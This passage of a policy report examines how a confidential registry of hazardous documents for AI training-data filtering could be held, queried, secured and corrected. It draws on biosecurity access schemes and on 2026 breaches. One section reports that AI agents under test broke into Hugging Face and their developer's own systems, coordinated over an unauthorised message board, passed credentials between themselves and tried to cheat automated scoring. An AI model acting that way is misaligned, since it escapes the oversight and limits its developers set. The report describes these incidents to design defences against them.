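Blind matching makes more sense when the partner's documents are private. A developer may not want to reveal what its crawler has collected, and it has strong reasons not to send users' conversations to another company. With blind matching, it can check whether a user has pasted a listed document without showing the text to anyone else. If there is a match, whoever runs the database still learns that one of the developer's users had a listed document, and possibly which document it was.

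Query limits also work better for conversations. Checking ten million long pasted passages a day takes 160 million evaluations, or a little over two core-hours per server. If the holder set the limit at that level, a dishonest developer would need about three and a half years to test the public crawl, even if it used its whole allowance. It could cut this to about 107 days by submitting only pages flagged by a word list like that of O'Brien and colleagues. But it would have to stop checking conversations in the meantime, and a change in its rate of matches might reveal what it was doing.

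## Who may hold, query and correct the registry

Somebody has to run the key servers and database for blind matching, and they will usually also decide what goes on the list. Each developer could do this for itself, or an independent body or a government could do it for many. Bloomfield and colleagues object to developers deciding in isolation which biological data to leave out of training, and recommend a joint process. A joint list of text would save a lot of review, but one break-in or bad decision would affect every developer that uses it.

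### Three possible custodians

The table shows a plausible arrangement for each custodian.

| | Each developer alone | Independent body | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the text | The developer's reviewers | The body's reviewers | Officials with security clearance |
| Who adds entries | The developer's filtering team | Developers propose, the body approves | An agency |
| Who queries | The developer's own data pipeline | Member developers | Every developer the law covers |
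| Who deletes entries | The filtering team | The body or an appeal panel | The agency or a court |
| What one break-in exposes | One developer's list, including entries from its users' chats | Entries from all members | Entries from all developers, perhaps with classified ones |
| What duplicated work it saves | None | Most review of public pages | The same, for more developers |

If six large developers each had experts review the same million documents, they would spend about 500,000 hours in total, compared with 83,000 for a shared body. The saving applies mainly to public pages, because a document from one company's chats may never reach another company.

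Sharing may also make theft less likely. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. With six separate registries, there is a 26 per cent chance that a thief gets into at least one, and any one of them would reveal many of the same public pages. With a single custodian, the chance stays at 5 per cent unless the custodian attracts more attackers or has weaker security than a large company, which is quite possible for a small non-profit.

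A shared body can limit the damage from a theft by holding only the keyed codes it needs for matching. It can split the key with two other organisations so that a thief has to break into at least two of the three. Text from private chats can stay with the developer that collected it.

A government that held the registry could make every developer take part. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules on pathogen data to bind all scientists, because the main US biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that accept government grants. A voluntary registry would have a similar gap, because a developer that didn't join would train on any hazardous text its own filter missed.

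Governments have a harder time winning trust. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who build, fund or study such tools. Some warned that a platform run by a US government laboratory could put off users in other countries. One said scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A developer would have a similar reason not to check its users' chats against a government list, since officials could learn from a match that one of those users had a listed document.

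For new pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would fall between the last two columns of the table. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, while institutional or regional committees handled the rest. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules enforced by a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. A registry body funded by developers' fees would not meet that standard, because it might be reluctant to refuse or expel the companies that pay for it.

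### How biologists control access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, already controls access to hazardous data from the Paraphrase Project. In that project, Microsoft and its partners found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software no longer recognised them. They worked on a fix confidentially for ten months before publishing.

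Under the scheme described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want the data tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Approved users sign an agreement that covers their particular use and includes non-disclosure terms.

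Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review indefinitely. A similar endowment would free a registry from depending on its members' fees.

Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organisation that appears to be IBBIS. Its data include records of which redesigned sequences screening software caught and which it missed, much like a registry of documents that filters fail to catch. The organisation expected to need staff to check every user and to pay lawyers to handle the agreements and export rules.

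A framework published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, sets four risk levels for biological AI tools. Anyone may download a tool at level 1. At level 2, the user must be identifiable and legitimate, and an institutional email address can help show this. At level 3, the user must also give a reason for access, offer firmer proof of identity, such as a video call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community. At level 4, the user needs a specific project, which the provider checks against funding documents or with a colleague at the same institution.

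Those checks apply to anyone who wants a full copy. Someone who only sends queries through an interface faces the checks for the level below, because the provider keeps control of the tool and can monitor its use.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies tiers to data instead of tools. It proposes that governments, research funders and others restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassess the restrictions. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes ordinary genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals and plants, and level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

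Each level adds controls to those of the level below. Level 1 requires managed access with audit logs and query limits. Level 2 adds accredited identities and hardware keys, level 3 adds approval of each use, and level 4 adds advance screening of users. At the top two levels, researchers work inside a secure environment.

CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, also plans to tier access to its data and tools by how easily somebody could misuse them. But adoption elsewhere may be slow. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, points out that promotion committees reward open releases and that hosting a controlled service costs money for years. A registry would face a different incentive problem, because a developer that contributes no reviews gets the same protection as one that contributes thousands. A shared body would probably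 have to charge for access or require each member to do a share of the reviews.

### When the user is a machine

All these schemes assume that a person or committee can consider each user's purpose, but most of a registry's queries come from software. A committee that spent one second on each document in the running example's crawl would need about 400 years. It can only approve the developer and the job in advance. For example, it could approve one check of a named crawl with a stated number of documents, and the key servers would stop answering queries once that number was reached.

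The IBBIS procedure therefore suits the archived text better than it suits the matching service. A researcher who wants to read 200 removed documents, or an auditor who wants a sample, can explain their purpose to a committee and sign an agreement. Such requests would probably be rare enough for experts to read each one properly.

The warning signs in NTI's framework also need to change for a registry. Carter and Butchello recommend watching the number and pattern of each user's queries, and suggest extra checks for heavy users. Some of their interviewees also saw identity checks as a way to keep bots out. But every honest user of a registry queries it billions of times with a bot, so heavy or automated use isn't in itself a sign of misuse. More useful signs would be queries outside the approved job, or a second run over a crawl that the developer has already checked.

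Lighter checks for people who only send queries also make less sense here. A developer that checks a whole crawl by blind matching learns as much about the crawl as one with a copy of the list, so both should pass the checks for holding a full copy. The lighter checks are reasonable for a developer that matches only chat logs, where query limits work better.

The secure environments of the Biosecurity Data Levels would suit a team that wants to train a new filter on the archive and take out only the filter's error rates. They offer little protection for matching, because the developer must take out the list of matches, which is the sensitive part. The proposed rules also cover only newly created data, which a laboratory can restrict before anyone publishes it. Most registry entries are already public, so only the selection information is left to protect.

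A custodian could still use the levels to divide the list, giving many developers the less dangerous entries as an ordinary hash list and keeping the worst 20,000 for blind matching under a separate key. But if a thief obtained those 20,000 entries and their key, the thief would have only 20,000 documents to read instead of a million.

### What intruders reached in 2026

Three cases from 2026 give some idea of what a registry's holder has to expect.

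In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still checking whether the break-in had affected data from partners or customers. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said its own customer data, products and services were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents got into systems beyond Hugging Face, and names the technology company Modal Labs.

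The agents were active at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't detect its agents' suspicious activity until 19 July. On a one-gigabit connection, a thief can copy the registry's 5 GB archive in 40 seconds and its 32 MB hash list in about a quarter of a second. Even with very good monitoring, the holder would learn of the theft only after the file had been copied, so a registry has to rely on keys that the thief can't reach from the same system.

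The second case involved Anthropic's business systems. AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, found a way in through outside suppliers' software in less than 12 hours. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

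Cathedral's account also lists meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages, including some about advanced models. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not confirm those categories and thought it was exaggerated to frame the findings as a national security matter.

Such an intrusion might well not have reached a registry on a separate research system, but it might still have exposed conversations about the registry. When reviewers ask a colleague in the office chat whether a paper belongs on the list, they put selection information into an ordinary business system, often with a link and a reason. The holder should keep these discussions inside the review tool.

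The third case concerns an insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Big Bang News mentions an FBI investigation. According to TechSpot, OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Nobody has established what, if anything, the device recorded. Encryption would not protect a registry against this kind of eavesdropping, because reviewers could reveal entries by discussing them aloud. Reviewers can reduce this risk by referring to entries by number instead of title.

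### Putting AI agents on the access list

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the July agents broke into its own internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. The company had switched off certain safeguards for the test, and argues that the ones it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Even so, a developer that plans only for outside thieves and disloyal staff overlooks the AI agents already running on its own machines.

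METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a contractor from another research group carried out the investigation. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials, and that around 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

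Limits on individual accounts are not enough. If the system that holds the archive's keys released 1,000 keys a day to each account, 1,200 agents with one account each could open all one million documents in a day. The limit has to apply to all of a developer's agents together, and an agent must not be able to use credentials that another agent passes to it.

Shivam reports that many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. An agent scored on how well it finds hazardous documents would have a similar motive to open the registry, which is effectively the answer key. So would an agent taking a test of dangerous knowledge, if the developer built the test from removed text.

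A developer will still want agents to do some of the work, because human experts are too slow to review a million documents. It can give a reviewing agent one document at a time, with no network access and no way to search the registry, and accept only a verdict and a reason code in return. Logs need the same care, because a transcript of an agent reading a removed document contains the document, and later training on that transcript would return the text to the training data.

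### Wrongful entries

A registry that nobody can inspect may also suppress legitimate science or speech. *Position*, the 2026 paper that calls alignment methods a "censor's toolkit", compares ways a government or company could make a model serve its purposes. Filtering the training data is the most difficult, because the censor needs access to the training pipeline and a lot of computing power and technical skill. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat information it never saw unless someone supplies it later.

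The paper doesn't discuss registries, but a shared one would remove most of the difficulty for a censor, who would only have to add an entry to the list. Each developer would then filter the text at its own expense. A government might not need to do this secretly. *Position* warns that a state can widen the legal meaning of harmful content, perhaps in the name of national security, and with a compulsory registry such a law would immediately affect every model.

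*Position* counts control over a model as misuse when it violates human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions. A secret list hides those decisions by design. The paper also supports having many different models, since no single one will be neutral. If developers share one registry, the same omission affects all their models, so a user who can't find something in one is less likely to find it in another than if each developer kept its own.

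*Position* also considers the objections that a government that wants to censor AI has simpler tools, such as banning foreign models, and that courts in liberal democracies can stop abuses. It replies that many countries lack laws against such abuses, and that in the United States the constitutional right to free speech may even protect a company that manipulates its own model.

A registry that stores embeddings and matches them with a loose threshold is more useful to a censor than one that stores exact hashes. A single embedding could remove news reports, criticism and scientific replies along with the original, while a censor using exact hashes would have to list nearly everything written about a subject to keep it out of a model.

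The custodian can watch for this by counting how many different pages each entry removes. A listed protocol might match a few dozen copies. If an entry starts to match 50,000 different pages, either the threshold is too loose or somebody chose the entry to remove that many. The custodian can suspend the entry until a person has looked at a sample of the pages.

### Correcting a list that stays secret

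#### Two reviewers and a recorded reason

Most wrongful entries will probably be honest mistakes, and a second reviewer can catch many of them. Suppose reviewers start with 37 million flagged documents, of which a million are dangerous, as in the audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Each reviewer misjudges one in 20 of the dangerous documents and one in 20 of the harmless ones. A single review puts 950,000 dangerous documents and 1.8 million harmless ones on the list. Having a second reviewer check every listed document adds about 7 per cent to the work and cuts the harmless entries to about 90,000, but it also removes 47,500 dangerous documents from the list.

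A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely when they follow the same guidance or see each other's verdicts. In a shared registry, the second reviewer should come from a different organisation, so that no company can list a rival's manual without outside agreement. Deleting an entry also needs two people, because a single insider could otherwise remove one to let dangerous text back into training data.

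Each reviewer should also record a reason that someone else can check. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules that ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, and recommend clear, technical criteria. A second reader can confirm or reject a reason such as "contains a complete method for producing an agent on the control list", whereas "could help an attacker" is so broad that it would justify listing almost any microbiology textbook.

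#### Expiry dates

Entries can become wrong, for example when a method turns out not to work or enters standard teaching. If every entry expired after three years, reviewers would have to reread about 333,000 documents a year in the running example, enough work for 14 full-time experts.

It would take less work to let an expired entry keep matching but send its next match to a reviewer. If hazardous pages return as rarely as the German university pages that Idahl and colleagues tracked, only about a third of the entries would need a second review. Corrections can also take longer than in a laboratory database, because a change to the registry affects only models that developers have yet to train. Researchers using a laboratory database may need data within days during an outbreak.

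#### Outside audit

*Position* recommends giving independent auditors access to information about how companies align their models. An auditor of a registry can estimate how common ordinary mistakes are from a small sample. If an auditor reads 300 entries chosen at random and finds no false ones, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all entries are false.

Random samples are poor at finding deliberate censorship. If somebody plants 100 false entries among a million, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including any. The auditor can instead start from text that should never be on the list, such as news archives, court rulings and the websites of political parties, and check whether any of it matches. With blind matching, the key server would need about eight minutes on one processor core to answer exact queries for ten million such documents. *Position*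 calls for standard tests of which information a model suppresses, and this check would be a similar test of the list.

The auditor will also see some documents that are correctly listed as hazardous, so the custodian must vet auditors as strictly as its own reviewers. The public can get totals, including the share of entries the auditor found to be wrong.

#### Appeals

Authors can rarely appeal an entry they don't know about, so the custodian should search for errors itself. Some authors will still suspect that models weren't trained on their work and ask whether it is listed. If the custodian answered directly, anyone could use appeals to learn which documents are in the registry.

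The custodian can avoid revealing which hazardous documents are listed by confirming a listing only after removing it as a mistake. An author sends in a document and shows that it is theirs, for instance by changing a page on their own website. A panel that had no part in the original decision checks whether the document is listed and, if so, whether it should be. If the entry was wrong, the panel deletes it and tells the author, which reveals nothing dangerous because the document is harmless. Otherwise, the panel tells the author that nothing has changed, whether the document is rightly listed or was never on the list.

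The panel also needs a deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues call for guaranteed response times, citing the data-access committees of the US National Institutes of Health, which can take months to consider a request and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The registry's panel should take equally long over listed and unlisted documents, because authors could otherwise infer from a quick reply that their document was not listed.
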